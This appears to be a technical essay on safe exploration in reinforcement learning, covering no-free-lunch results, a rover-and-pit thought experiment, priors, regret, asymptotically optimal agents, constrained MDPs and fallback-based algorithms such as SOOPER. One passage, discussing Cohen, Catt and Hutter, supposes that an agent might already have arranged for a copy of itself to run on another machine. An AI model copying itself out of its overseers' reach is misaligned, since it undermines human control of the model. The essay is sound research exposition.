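Wolpert and Schaffer made a similar point about prediction in the 1990s with their no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors on one sequence, one error on three sequences, two errors on another three, and three errors on the last. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

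Wolpert's theorem extends this to algorithms that learn to classify examples. Every algorithm has an expected error of one half on examples outside its training data, averaged uniformly over all possible learning situations. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that an algorithm's success on such examples depends on how well it is "aligned" with the real world. An untried action is like an example outside the training data because the learner's observations do not determine the action's outcome unless an assumption connects the two.

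Wolpert's theorem differs from the two-planet proof mainly in that it is about an average. Critics have objected that a uniform average describes a universe in which learning is impossible by definition, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that Wolpert never justified using it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) also attributes the result to treating all distributions as equally likely. This objection does not affect the two-planet proof, which uses no average and assigns no probabilities to the planets. The proof requires only that the class contain one harmful planet that looks like Firm.

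The proof for the collapsing ledge can also use an average. Whatever probabilities the learner chooses, its chance of failure averaged over the k worlds is exactly 1 − 1/k, so all learners are equally good on average, as in Wolpert's theorem. In at least one world, the learner's chance of failure must therefore be at least 1 − 1/k. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a worst-case no-free-lunch theorem the same way, averaging over all ways of labelling the examples to show that every learner has some task on which its error is at least one tenth with probability at least one tenth. Averaging in these proofs doesn't require any assumption about how often each world occurs.

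Sterkenburg and Grünwald also prefer a worst-case form: for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The rover's planets are an example. A rover that always drives east does well on Firm, where a cautious one earns nothing, but only the cautious one survives on Pit.

Classification also differs from safe exploration in how the learner gets its data. A classifier receives its training labels at no risk, and if it misclassifies an example, the correct label becomes more data. The rover can get the missing observation only by taking the action whose safety is in question. But the rover can decline to move, while a classifier has to give an answer. The two-planet result therefore forces a safe learner to stay inactive, and the learner is forced into error only in the ledge example.

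The problem of induction, usually credited to David Hume, underlies both results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald present it as a fork, in which neither logic alone nor experience can show that inferences from past to future will succeed. Logic cannot, because it is no contradiction to suppose that they fail. Experience cannot, because an argument from past success to future success is itself such an inference. They compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the part about logic. The two-planet proof belongs there too, since nothing in the rover's history contradicts Pit. The part about experience applies to the objection that every new cell has been firm so far. Ten firm cells are evidence about the eleventh only if cells tend to resemble one another, which is the kind of assumption the rover lacks.

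Hume's doubt goes further than the proof because it also covers actions the learner has tried. Modelling the environment as an MDP, which assumes that the transition probabilities never change, removes much of this doubt. But if outcomes are random, a few harmless trials do not certify an action. An action that leads to the pit 1% of the time has a 37% chance of causing no harm in 100 trials. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a related result about learning a standard kind of certificate that a policy reaches its target with probability 1. Even if the learner can sample the environment freely, no algorithm can learn a correct certificate with high probability from a number of samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence. The number needed also depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner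 does not know, and an environment with three states is enough to show this.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in a reply to Hume that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, accepts that every inductive inference requires some assumption but denies that they all require the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore treat many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, data and a model, and judge their performance relative to the model. Safety certificates are likewise relative to a model class. The proof shows that every guarantee of safe exploration needs some restriction on that class, but different guarantees can use different restrictions.

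### The exact condition for a safe learner

Since a learner is a policy that may depend on the whole history, a safe learner exists for a model class exactly when there is a policy π such that

Pr(the learner never enters an unsafe state, under π in M) ≥ 1 − δ for every environment M in the class.

As the collapsing ledge shows, it is not enough for each environment to have a safe policy of its own.

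Raskin and Sankur study this condition for a finite set of environments with the same states and actions. One of their examples is a medical guideline for two groups of patients who respond differently to treatment, where doctors cannot tell beforehand which group a patient belongs to. The guideline may depend on how the patient has reacted so far, but it has to work for both groups.

If the class is finite and safety must be certain, a computer can check the condition by tracking which environments still fit the history. Let a situation consist of the learner's current state and the set of environments that remain possible. The computer starts with all situations whose current state is safe. It then deletes every situation in which each available action could lead, in at least one of the remaining environments, to an unsafe state or a deleted situation, and repeats this step until there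 is nothing left to delete. A safe learner exists exactly when the starting situation, in which the whole class is still possible, is never deleted.

For the rover, the procedure keeps the situation "cell 0, Firm or Pit" because "stay" leads back to it. For the collapsing ledge, the procedure deletes the starting situation in the first round because each direction leads to the pit in some world.

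A simpler method merges all the environments into one that allows every transition that any of them allows. A policy that is certain to be safe in the merged environment is safe in all of them, but merging discards what the learner has found out. If the ledge has a signpost that correctly shows the safe direction, a rover that reads "3" knows that it is in world 3. In the merged environment, however, direction 3 may still lead to the pit, because it does so in other worlds. Raskin and Sankur similarly describe methods that treat the uncertainty at each step as independent of the others as overly pessimistic.

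Checking the condition becomes harder if the learner may take some risk. With two environments, Raskin and Sankur can decide in polynomial time whether a policy is safe with certainty in both. When each environment has its own required probability of safety, the problem is NP-hard, even if the learner can never return to a state it has left.

### A safe start and transfer

The rover in cell 0 meets the exact condition by staying there forever, so an assumption can guarantee that a safe learner exists without letting it do anything useful. We therefore ask whether each assumption gives the learner a safe start, meaning a policy with a certificate before the learner has any data, and whether it provides transfer, meaning that observations from actions the learner can safely take rule out harm from actions it has never tried.

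Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that exploration cannot expand without transfer. They represent prior knowledge by assigning to each state-action pair a set of possible next states that includes the true one. A feasible zone is a set of pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state has an action in the zone, so the learner can use these pairs indefinitely.

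Suppose a zone is as large as current knowledge allows, and an update then lets it grow. The added state-action pairs must now lead only to states in the enlarged zone. Under the old knowledge, at least one of them could have led elsewhere, since otherwise the zone would already have included them. So the update must have ruled out a possible outcome for some pair outside the old zone, even though all the learner's data come from inside it.

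Continuity is one of several sources of transfer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the environment must have some form of continuity, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results, but their proof requires less. For example, if the class contains only planets where tremors never occur near a pit, a single tremor shows that "east" is safe, without any notion of similarity or distance.

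*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives the learner an initial set of safe states. The learner uses the transitions it has observed to narrow down the possible outcomes of an action in a state where it has not tried that action.

An assumption can provide a safe start without transfer, or the reverse. The class {Firm, Pit} gives the rover a safe start, since it can stay in cell 0, but no transfer. Suppose instead that the rover on the collapsing ledge will come to more ledges later, and that the same direction is safe on all of them. If it survives its first move, it knows the safe direction on every later ledge. This class provides complete transfer, but with ten directions, no learner can guarantee more than a 10% chance of surviving the first move.

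## Whether probabilistic, Bayesian or long-run guarantees avoid the problem

Allowing the rover a small chance of failure δ barely helps it leave cell 0, because its chance of ever driving east is then at most δ. This bound applies when the guarantee must hold on every planet in the class. A designer might accept a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over the possible planets, in the long run, or for expected costs.

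### Averaging over the possible planets

A Bayesian guarantee limits the learner's average risk under its prior, the belief it starts with. If the prior gives Pit a probability of 1%, driving east has an average risk of 1%, so a designer who tolerates that risk can let the rover go. If the prior gives Pit a probability of 5%, the same designer can let the rover drive east with a probability of at most 20%. The rover has observed nothing in either case, so the difference comes only from the prior.

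A limit on the average risk usefully limits the risk on the real planet only if the prior gives that planet enough weight. If the real planet has prior probability w, it contributes w times the rover's risk there to the average, so an average of at most δ caps the risk there at δ/w. With δ = 1%, the cap is 2% when w is 50%, but 100% when w is 1%, which is no protection. If the prior is spread evenly over a thousand planets, the designer has to limit the average risk to 1 in 100,000 to guarantee a risk of at most 1% on each.

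### Why the prior must link one cell to the next

A prior can justify the rover's first move, but whether that move makes later ones safer depends on how the prior relates the cells to one another.

Suppose every new cell has a 1% chance of being a pit, independently of the others. The rover's chance of surviving 100 new cells is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it survives, the next cell still has a 1% chance of being a pit, because independence means that the first 100 cells provide no information about it.

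Suppose instead that all cells share a single pit rate r, which the rover does not know, and that r has prior density 99(1 − r)⁹⁸. The average rate is still 1%, so the first move is as risky as before. But the chance of surviving 100 cells is now 99/199, about 50%, and after 100 firm cells the risk of the next one has fallen to 0.5%. In the most extreme case, the prior gives a 99% probability that every cell is firm and a 1% probability that every cell is a pit. A rover with that prior takes a 1% risk on its first move and none afterwards.

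Moldovan and Abbeel write that safe exploration usually requires correlations between the unknown parts of the dynamics, and that most work assumes independence to make computation easier. The correlations must also be of the right kind. If pits lie at regular but unknown intervals, a long run of firm cells can make the next cell more likely to contain a pit.

### One bridge, three priors

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a prior matters in practice. Their agent has to cross a slippery bridge in a 20-by-20 grid. A move goes in the intended direction 96% of the time and in each of the four other possible ways 1% of the time. The agent can see which cells within two steps are unsafe. If it enters an unsafe cell, the episode ends and the agent starts again.

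The agent uses a Dirichlet model. For each state-action pair, it keeps a weight for every possible next state and adds 1 to that weight whenever it sees the transition. It estimates the transition's probability by dividing the weight by the sum of the weights for that pair. Its beliefs about different pairs are independent, so experience with one pair never changes the estimates for another.

The prior is the set of starting weights. Mitta and colleagues gave every unintended outcome a weight of 1 and varied the weight of the intended one. In each case the agent was supposed to avoid actions with an estimated risk above 1%. The failure figures are averages over ten runs.

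| Starting weight of the intended move | Initial estimate for each slip | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 6.25% | 0.5 | 500 |
| 96 | 1% | 14.4 | 500 |

Although the prior in the last row is exactly right about the bridge, the agent that used it failed far more often than the one with a weight of 12. It correctly estimated that standing next to an unsafe cell carried a risk of about 1% per step, accepted that risk, and sometimes slipped. The agent with a weight of 12 overestimated the risk and kept one cell further away.

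The agent with equal weights did worst because it kept repeating actions it had first chosen at random. Near danger, it estimated every action's risk at more than 1%, and in that case the algorithm takes the action with the lowest estimate. The estimates were equal at first, so the agent chose at random. If the choice turned out well, that action then had the lowest estimate, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one cell its first choice was "stay", so it stayed there until it slipped. Even so, a standard learner with a penalty for failures did much worse than this agent, with 990.5 failures in 1,500 episodes.

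A pessimistic prior does not always solve the problem either. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with a weight of 12 failed 14.5 times in 500 episodes and crossed the bridge only 17.6 times. They conclude that anyone who wants safety guarantees must accept that the agent may never explore the whole environment.

### Heaven or Hell

A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per step tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues use the Heaven or Hell problem to show why such a guarantee needs assumptions. In this problem, the learner has to choose between two actions without knowing which leads to Heaven.

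Suppose the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and let p be the probability that the learner picks the first action. Over T steps, its expected regret is pT if the second action leads to Heaven and (1 − p)T if the first does. One of these is at least T/2, so in one of the two worlds the expected regret per step is at least one half, however long the run lasts.

Adding a safe option doesn't help. Suppose the rover earns ½ per step in cell 0, 1 per step on the firm ground further east, and nothing in the pit. If it drives east after t of its T steps, its regret is t/2 in Firm and (T − t)/2 in Pit. These add up to T/2 for every t, including t = T, when the rover never leaves cell 0. So its regret is at least T/4 on one of the planets. Waiting longer keeps the rover safe for longer but increases its regret in Firm.

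Regret also reflects harm only if the harm reduces reward. The original rover received no reward whether it stayed where it was or fell into the pit. If it falls in on Pit, its regret is zero, because even the best policy on Pit would have received no reward.

### How regret guarantees get around the problem

According to Plaut and colleagues, the most common way to avoid the problem is to assume that the learner can recover from every error, for instance because it can be reset or because the environment has a finite diameter.

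If the environment resets after each episode, a fall loses only the reward from the rest of that episode. If episodes last H steps and the reward per step is at most 1, ten falls add at most 10H to the regret, which is negligible when averaged over thousands of episodes. This calculation counts only the lost reward and leaves out the cost of replacing a destroyed rover.

Measuring regret from the state the learner has already reached is a less obvious form of the same assumption. This measure compares the learner's actions with those of a reference policy in the states the learner visits, whether or not the reference policy would have reached them. Once a learner is in Hell, all actions are equally bad, so after a million steps its average regret is practically zero, although it has earned almost no reward. The measure leaves out the one decision that mattered, which was the action that led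 to Hell. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

Other papers rely on prior knowledge. Some assume that the learner knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. Others assume that it knows a completely safe policy and receives periodic resets. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor.

### Agents that must try everything

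Asymptotic optimality is weaker than low regret because it requires only that the agent eventually behave as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker requirement leads to ruin in a dangerous world.

Their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The value V of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h, is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled so that maximal reward forever has a value of 1. V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate,

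V*(ν, h_t) − V(π, ν, h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1,

where h_t is the history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first t steps tends to zero. Both definitions start from the history the agent actually has, so an agent at the bottom of a pit can satisfy them.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, which says that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximal reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time from some point on. An agent that had reached that point would have no reason to keep exploring.

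Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose instead that, in some recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries an action nine times and then never again. A second environment could behave just like the real one until the tenth trial and give maximal reward forever after it. The agent never makes the tenth trial, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and acts the same way in both. In the second environment, one more trial would have a value of 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that does not shrink to zero. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works for any number of trials, and induction extends it from single actions to any computable behaviour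 that lasts a fixed number of steps.

The two-planet proof shows that a safe learner must avoid an untried action that might lead to a pit. By similar reasoning, an asymptotically optimal agent must take an untried action if it might lead to paradise.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an event "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a computable policy has at least a fixed probability ε > 0 of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. An agent that tries everything will follow that policy repeatedly. After n separate attempts, the chance that the event still has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, a thousand attempts leave a chance of about 1 in 23,000. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. The conclusion is slightly weaker for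 weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it covers only opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter discuss three agents known to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. One of them, the Thompson sampling agent, repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. All three agents try everything even where the No Heaven assumption is false, so the conclusion applies to them without it.

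### Whether "destroyed or incapacitated" is a fair description

The theorem concerns events that either happen or become inaccessible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" if destruction has become inaccessible to it. One can object that this term is too pessimistic, since a chess program cannot destroy itself and nobody would call it incapacitated. They accept this for chess programs, but argue that a person or an autopilot could not lose all means of self-destruction without also losing a great deal of ordinary capacity. They point out that psychiatric hospitals treat even pens as dangerous.

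That reply is plausible for most real machines, though it is not part of the proof. A rover that drops onto a wide plain without pits can no longer destroy itself but can still do useful work. Destruction also becomes inaccessible under the definition if the agent's chance of causing it shrinks towards zero, as it might for an agent that keeps adding safeguards. The theorem allows these better outcomes but gives no reason to expect them, and until one occurs the agent keeps trying whatever dangerous behaviour is still available to it.

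"Destroyed" has no fixed definition in the paper either. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider calling an agent destroyed when all its future rewards are zero, but such an agent might already have arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine. They regard the open definition as a strength because the theorem holds for every event, so the reader can choose which one counts as destruction. They offer sceptics a formal definition, under which destruction is the set of histories that a particular human would, with probability above 90%, judge to show a destroyed agent.

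No sensible designer would demand good performance in every computable environment, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The theorem does not apply to an agent that rules such environments out, but ruling them out requires assuming something about actions the agent has not tried.

A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether. In an example by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown time and 1 from then on, but with prior probability ½ that time never comes. The agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that action 1 will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another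 trial is then no longer worth the lost reward, so the agent stops exploring, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter call reasonable.

But how much such an agent explores depends on its prior. Trying action 1 is worthwhile only if the chance that it works is above 1 in 11. If the prior probability that it never works were 95% instead of 50%, the agent would never try it. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

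### Learning from a limited number of violations

A designer who can tolerate some harm can ask how much of it learning requires. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study learners that start without a model of their environment. They state that unsafe events during training are "unavoidable" for such learners, and they aim to limit those events.

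The simplest case that Castellano and colleagues consider has K machines. Machine a causes damage with probability μₐ each time the learner uses it, and a safe machine has μₐ = 0. The learner keeps trying machines and discards each one the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe one does damage at most once. They call the expected number of uses of unsafe machines exposure. An unsafe machine takes 1/μₐ uses on average to cause damage, so exposure is at most the sum of 1/μₐ over all the unsafe machines. If three of ten machines are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 100%, 10% and 1%, exposure is at most 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 uses, with at most three damaging events. Regret in such problems keeps growing forever, but exposure stops growing once the learner has found every unsafe machine.

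"Almost sure certainty" means that the machines left at the end cause damage with probability zero, but the learner has no way of knowing when it has reached the end. If it chooses uniformly among the remaining machines, it needs at most 1,270 uses on average to find the three unsafe ones. This bound relies on every unsafe machine having a damage probability of at least 1%. If hazards of one in a million are possible, the bound rises to 12.7 million uses. Trial and error can therefore certify safety at a known time only if the designer assumes a minimum probability for any hazard.

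Tolerating a little damage makes the sorting harder, because the learner can no longer discard a machine at the first accident and has to run a statistical test on each. Suppose it accepts machines with a damage probability of up to 10%, wants to keep those below 5%, and allows a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a machine it wants to keep. The expected number of uses per unsafe machine is then at most 146.

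Castellano and colleagues extend the method to MDPs. The learner marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is already marked, so the marks spread backwards from the damage to the dead ends before it. The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most (L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA + 1), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and L is the longest delay before a bad choice shows. For 10 states, 2 actions, ρ = 0.1 and a delay of 3 steps, the bound is about 2,400 samples.

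The proof assumes the learner can sample any state-action pair at any time, which is possible in a simulator but not with a single rover. The bound on exposure also assumes that the learner survives its accidents.

### What "zero violation" costs

Some recent algorithms are guaranteed to have zero constraint violation throughout learning in constrained MDPs, which limit a policy's expected cost to a threshold τ. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents such an algorithm for learners with several competing rewards. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the constraint.

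Violation here means the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds τ, so a single run may still cause harm. Li and colleagues also assume that the learner starts with a policy whose expected cost, γ, is known and strictly below τ.

The first episode shows how the algorithm uses this knowledge. Before it has any data, it runs the known policy with probability

ψ = (d − τ)/(d − γ),

where d is the highest possible cost, and a uniformly random policy otherwise. Even if the random policy is as bad as it can be, the expected cost is (1 − ψ)d + ψγ, which equals τ. In later episodes the algorithm replaces the random policy with one it has learned, calculates the highest expected cost that the data still allow for it, and mixes in enough of the known policy to stay below the threshold.

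Suppose the rover's episodes last one step, falling into the pit has a cost of 1, staying has a cost of 0, and τ is 1%. Then ψ is 99%, and in the remaining 1% of cases the rover picks an action at random and may drive into the pit. This is consistent with the two-planet bound, which also allows a 1% chance of driving east. On Pit, the guarantee would permit one lost rover per hundred episodes on average, while still counting zero violation in every episode. τ also cannot be zero, because costs are never negative and γ must be strictly smaller than τ, so the method does not cover the requirement that the rover never fall.

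Li and colleagues then weaken the assumptions so that the learner knows the safe policy but not its cost. The learner runs that policy until it has measured the cost well enough, and it still commits no violation. With one constraint, costs of at most 1 per episode, a margin of 0.1 between γ and τ, 100,000 episodes and 99% confidence, their bound allows about 14,000 episodes of running only this policy.

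If the learner knows only that some strictly safe policy exists, it has to find one, and it may violate the constraint during this estimation phase. The total violation is at most d times the length of the phase, a bound that assumes the worst in every episode. Li and colleagues call it constant because it does not grow with the number of later episodes, but it can still be large. The worst-case length of the phase grows roughly like H⁴S²A/ϱ², where H is the number of steps per episode and ϱ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraints. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and a margin of 0.1, this expression is 200 million, before constants and logarithms.

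Li and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of a safe policy does not make learning safe if the learner does not know which policy it is. They consider it realistic to make the stronger assumption that a safe policy is known, because engineers often have a cautious one, such as a rule-based driving controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits.

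## What a known safe starting region and known unsafe labels provide

A cautious policy that engineers already trust gives a learner something safe to do from its first step. For the rover, "stay" is such a policy. It is safe forever but gives the rover no information about "east".

### What a safe seed must contain

A safe seed is a set of states and actions that the designers know to be safe before learning starts. To be usable, it must be what Yang and colleagues call a feasible zone, a set of safe states that the learner can remain in. An aircraft in level flight, for example, is safe for the moment but cannot stop in mid-air, so its seed has to include a manoeuvre, such as circling over known terrain, that keeps it in safe states.

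A fallback policy is known beforehand to keep the learner safe starting from any state in a given set. With one, the learner can leave the seed as long as the fallback works from every state it might reach. The novice helicopter pilot's fallback is to let the helicopter drop, which works from any height at which a drop does no damage.

A larger seed gives the learner more room to move but no information about cells outside the seed. Even if the designers know that cells 0 to 9 are firm, the two-planet bound still applies to entering cell 10 unless another assumption links cell 10 to the known cells. SafeMDP, an algorithm for exploring Mars-like terrain, therefore combines its seed with a smoothness assumption, and learners in linear control combine an initial safe controller with limits on the unknown parameters.

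### What a complete list of unsafe states leaves open

Designers may also know which states are unsafe. A label marks a state as safe or unsafe, and its usefulness depends on when the learner receives it. A sensor that detects a pit only once the rover is inside it labels only the current state. That label is useful to a learner that survives its accidents, like the one Castellano and colleagues study, but it comes too late for the rover. To avoid the first accident, the rover needs labels for states it has not visited, for example from a map that marks every pit.

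Even a complete and correct list of unsafe states cannot certify any untried action as safe if the dynamics are unrestricted. For any environment M in the class, any action a that the learner has never tried in state s, and any unsafe state u, let M′ be identical to M except that a leads from s to u with probability 1. The labels are the same in M′, because they describe states and only a transition has changed. If nothing else restricts the dynamics, M′ also belongs to the class. The learner cannot distinguish M′ from M until it takes a in s, so the two-planet bound applies to that action.

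A chemical plant operator, for example, may know that any temperature above 200 °C is dangerous without knowing whether an unmarked valve heats or cools the reactor. The original rover was in the same position from the start, since it knew that the pit was its only unsafe state.

### Adding a limit on movement

Suppose the rover is on a fenced field of five by five cells, with a pit in the centre and firm ground everywhere else. It has a correct map and can always locate itself on it. Its actions are "stay", "north", "east", "south" and "west". It has never tried the last four, and their names may be misleading. Four untried actions in each of the 24 firm cells make 96 untried state-action pairs.

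The number of these pairs with a certificate depends on what other information the rover has. The movement limit in the table is one cell per step, horizontally or vertically.

| What the rover knows besides the map | Untried pairs with a certificate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 96 |
| "Stay" works in every firm cell | 0 of 96 |
| No action moves it more than one cell | 0 of 96 |
| Both of these | 80 of 96 |
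| Both, and each other action moves it in the named direction or not at all | 92 of 96 |

Knowing only that "stay" works gives the rover a safe start, but an untried action could still take it straight from a corner into the pit. If only the movement limit is known, the rover can safely take any three actions from a corner, because a corner is four cells from the pit. However, the class then includes a planet on which every action, even "stay", moves the rover one cell closer to the pit, so no policy can keep the rover safe there for more than three steps.

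Together, the two assumptions certify 80 of the 96 pairs of cell and action. Twenty of the firm cells do not border the pit, so any action taken in them ends on firm ground, where the rover can stay forever. In the four cells next to the pit, any of the 16 untried actions might lead into it, so a sound shield blocks them all. If the actions do what their names suggest, only four of them are harmful, and knowing the directions would certify the other twelve. Under a looser limit, where the rover might move two cells in one step, only 48 pairs have a certificate.

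A certified action can still end exploration. If the rover doesn't know the directions, an untried action may carry it into a cell next to the pit. It is safe there, but it has to remain because "stay" is the only certified action.

The rover has all 80 certificates before it moves, and trying the actions adds none, because each trial reveals only what one action does in one cell. Experience would help if the rover had no map but could see every cell within two steps, like the bridge-crossing agent of Mitta and colleagues. Each move would then reveal new labels, which the rover could use to certify actions in a neighbouring cell before entering it. This transfer between cells depends on both the sensor and the movement limit.

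### Room to brake

Unlike the rover on the field, a vehicle with momentum cannot stop at once. Suppose a faster rover drives along a row of cells. Each action can change its speed by at most 1 cell per step, and the rover then moves at the new speed. At a speed of 3, an untried action may raise the speed to 4 and carry the rover four cells forward.

A check that covers only the next step would therefore require four clear cells, which is too few. If the pit begins in the fifth cell, the rover ends the step right in front of it at a speed of 4. This is a dead end, because the rover moves three more cells in the next step even if it brakes at once. If braking reliably lowers the speed by 1 per step, the rover needs another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop, so the untried action has a certificate only if the next ten cells are firm.

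The margin depends on a braking action that the designers know works. Without one, no margin in front of a pit is large enough, because the class contains a planet on which nothing slows the rover down. More generally, an untried action can be certified as safe if a fallback is known to work from every state the action might lead to.

### A fallback that takes over before it is too late

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for systems with continuous states. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that may come from a simulator or earlier data. The expected total cost of an episode, discounted by a factor γ at each step, must stay within a budget d.

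They make four assumptions:

1. The next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is unknown.
2. The dynamics f, the reward and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast they change, and the learner knows the limits.
3. f belongs to a class of regular functions, and the learner knows an upper bound on its complexity.
4. The cautious policy stays within the budget under all dynamics that the prior knowledge leaves possible. In addition, its true expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

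The learner also needs a model whose error bounds contain the true f at every state and action, throughout training, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The fourth assumption provides the safe start. The third provides transfer by letting data from one state narrow down f at others. If f could be anything, uncertainty about an untried action would never shrink.

Before each action, the learner calculates

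Φ = c + γᵗ · Q(s, a),

where c is the discounted cost so far in the episode and t is the current step. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a once and following the cautious policy from then on. It includes a penalty for every step at which the model is uncertain, which makes it at least as high as the expected cost under the worst dynamics that the model still allows. If Φ is below d, the learner takes its action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

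Suppose the budget is 10, the learner has spent 4, and γᵗ is 0.5. If Q is 8, Φ is 8 and the action goes ahead. If the uncertainty penalty raises Q to 14, Φ is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

The safety proof works by induction. The fourth assumption ensures that the learner can stay within the budget by handing over control at the start of an episode. Whenever an action passes the test, the learner can also stay within the budget by handing over control right after it, because Q includes the cost of doing so. The learner therefore has this option at every step, and Wendl and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

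They also prove that the total regret after N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the learner can still find out about f from data. This bound is useful only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N.

The guarantee is about expected cost, so a single run may exceed the budget. Each episode also begins with a reset. Wendl and colleagues list two open problems, which are guarantees for particular states and learning from a single run without resets. Their main analysis assumes the cost of every state and action is known, which corresponds to a complete map of labels. They sketch an extension to unknown costs, but it requires the cost function to be regular in the same way as f.

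### How SOOPER performed

The learner trains its own policy in simulated runs of its model. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still have earned. This favours routes that avoid a takeover, provided they earn more. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues tested a version without these early endings on two tasks, and in both the learner continued to incur high costs.

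They compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. They trained the cautious policies under altered dynamics and then let all methods continue under the true ones. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training in every task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also met the constraint. They generally estimated costs from batches of 128 runs, so these results, like the theorem, are about average safety.

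They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 control decisions per second. Across five seeds, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the constraint throughout. Touching a tyre counts more against the constraint when the car has more kinetic energy, so a limit above zero can allow gentle contact.

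In a second experiment with the car, the researchers derived the cautious policy from 25,000 recorded transitions, or about ten minutes of driving. They had collected this data with the policy from the first experiment, which was already cautious.

Another test compared two fallbacks in a task where a simulated robot must find a small goal among obstacles: a hand-written braking policy and a policy trained on an easier version with a goal twice as large. Braking kept the robot within its constraint, but the robot learned more slowly than with the trained policy. When the learner had to train its own policy from scratch, it did not converge within 200 episodes with either fallback. So a fallback that can already do part of the task can speed up learning as well as keep the learner safe.

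In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their experiments. SOOPER also met the constraint when they violated the first assumption by adding random disturbances to the actions. But the theorem applies only if the error bounds contain the true dynamics, and agreement between the networks does not prove this.

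### Where the fallback does not work

The fourth assumption requires the cautious policy to be at least as safe as the best policy from every state, including states the learner has never visited. The regret bound depends on this requirement, but the safety proof doesn't. Wendl and colleagues write that without it, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that let the cautious policy take over at any moment without exceeding the budget.

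Suppose the rover can cross a crumbling bridge safely if it keeps moving, but the bridge collapses if it stops. If the fallback is "stay", the rover can never start to cross, because the bridge would collapse if the fallback took over halfway. The rover stays safe, but it can't reach the other side, even if everything worth reaching is there.

### Escaping from unknown states

The algorithm E4 has no resets, so it needs a way back from any state it explores. It extends E3, Kearns and Singh's 2002 algorithm, which divides states into known and unknown ones. A state is known once the learner has tried every action in it often enough to estimate the results accurately. E3 either exploits its estimates for the known states or heads for an unknown state, where it takes the action it has tried least. E4 adds an escape policy that leads back to the known states, and a budget for expected cost.

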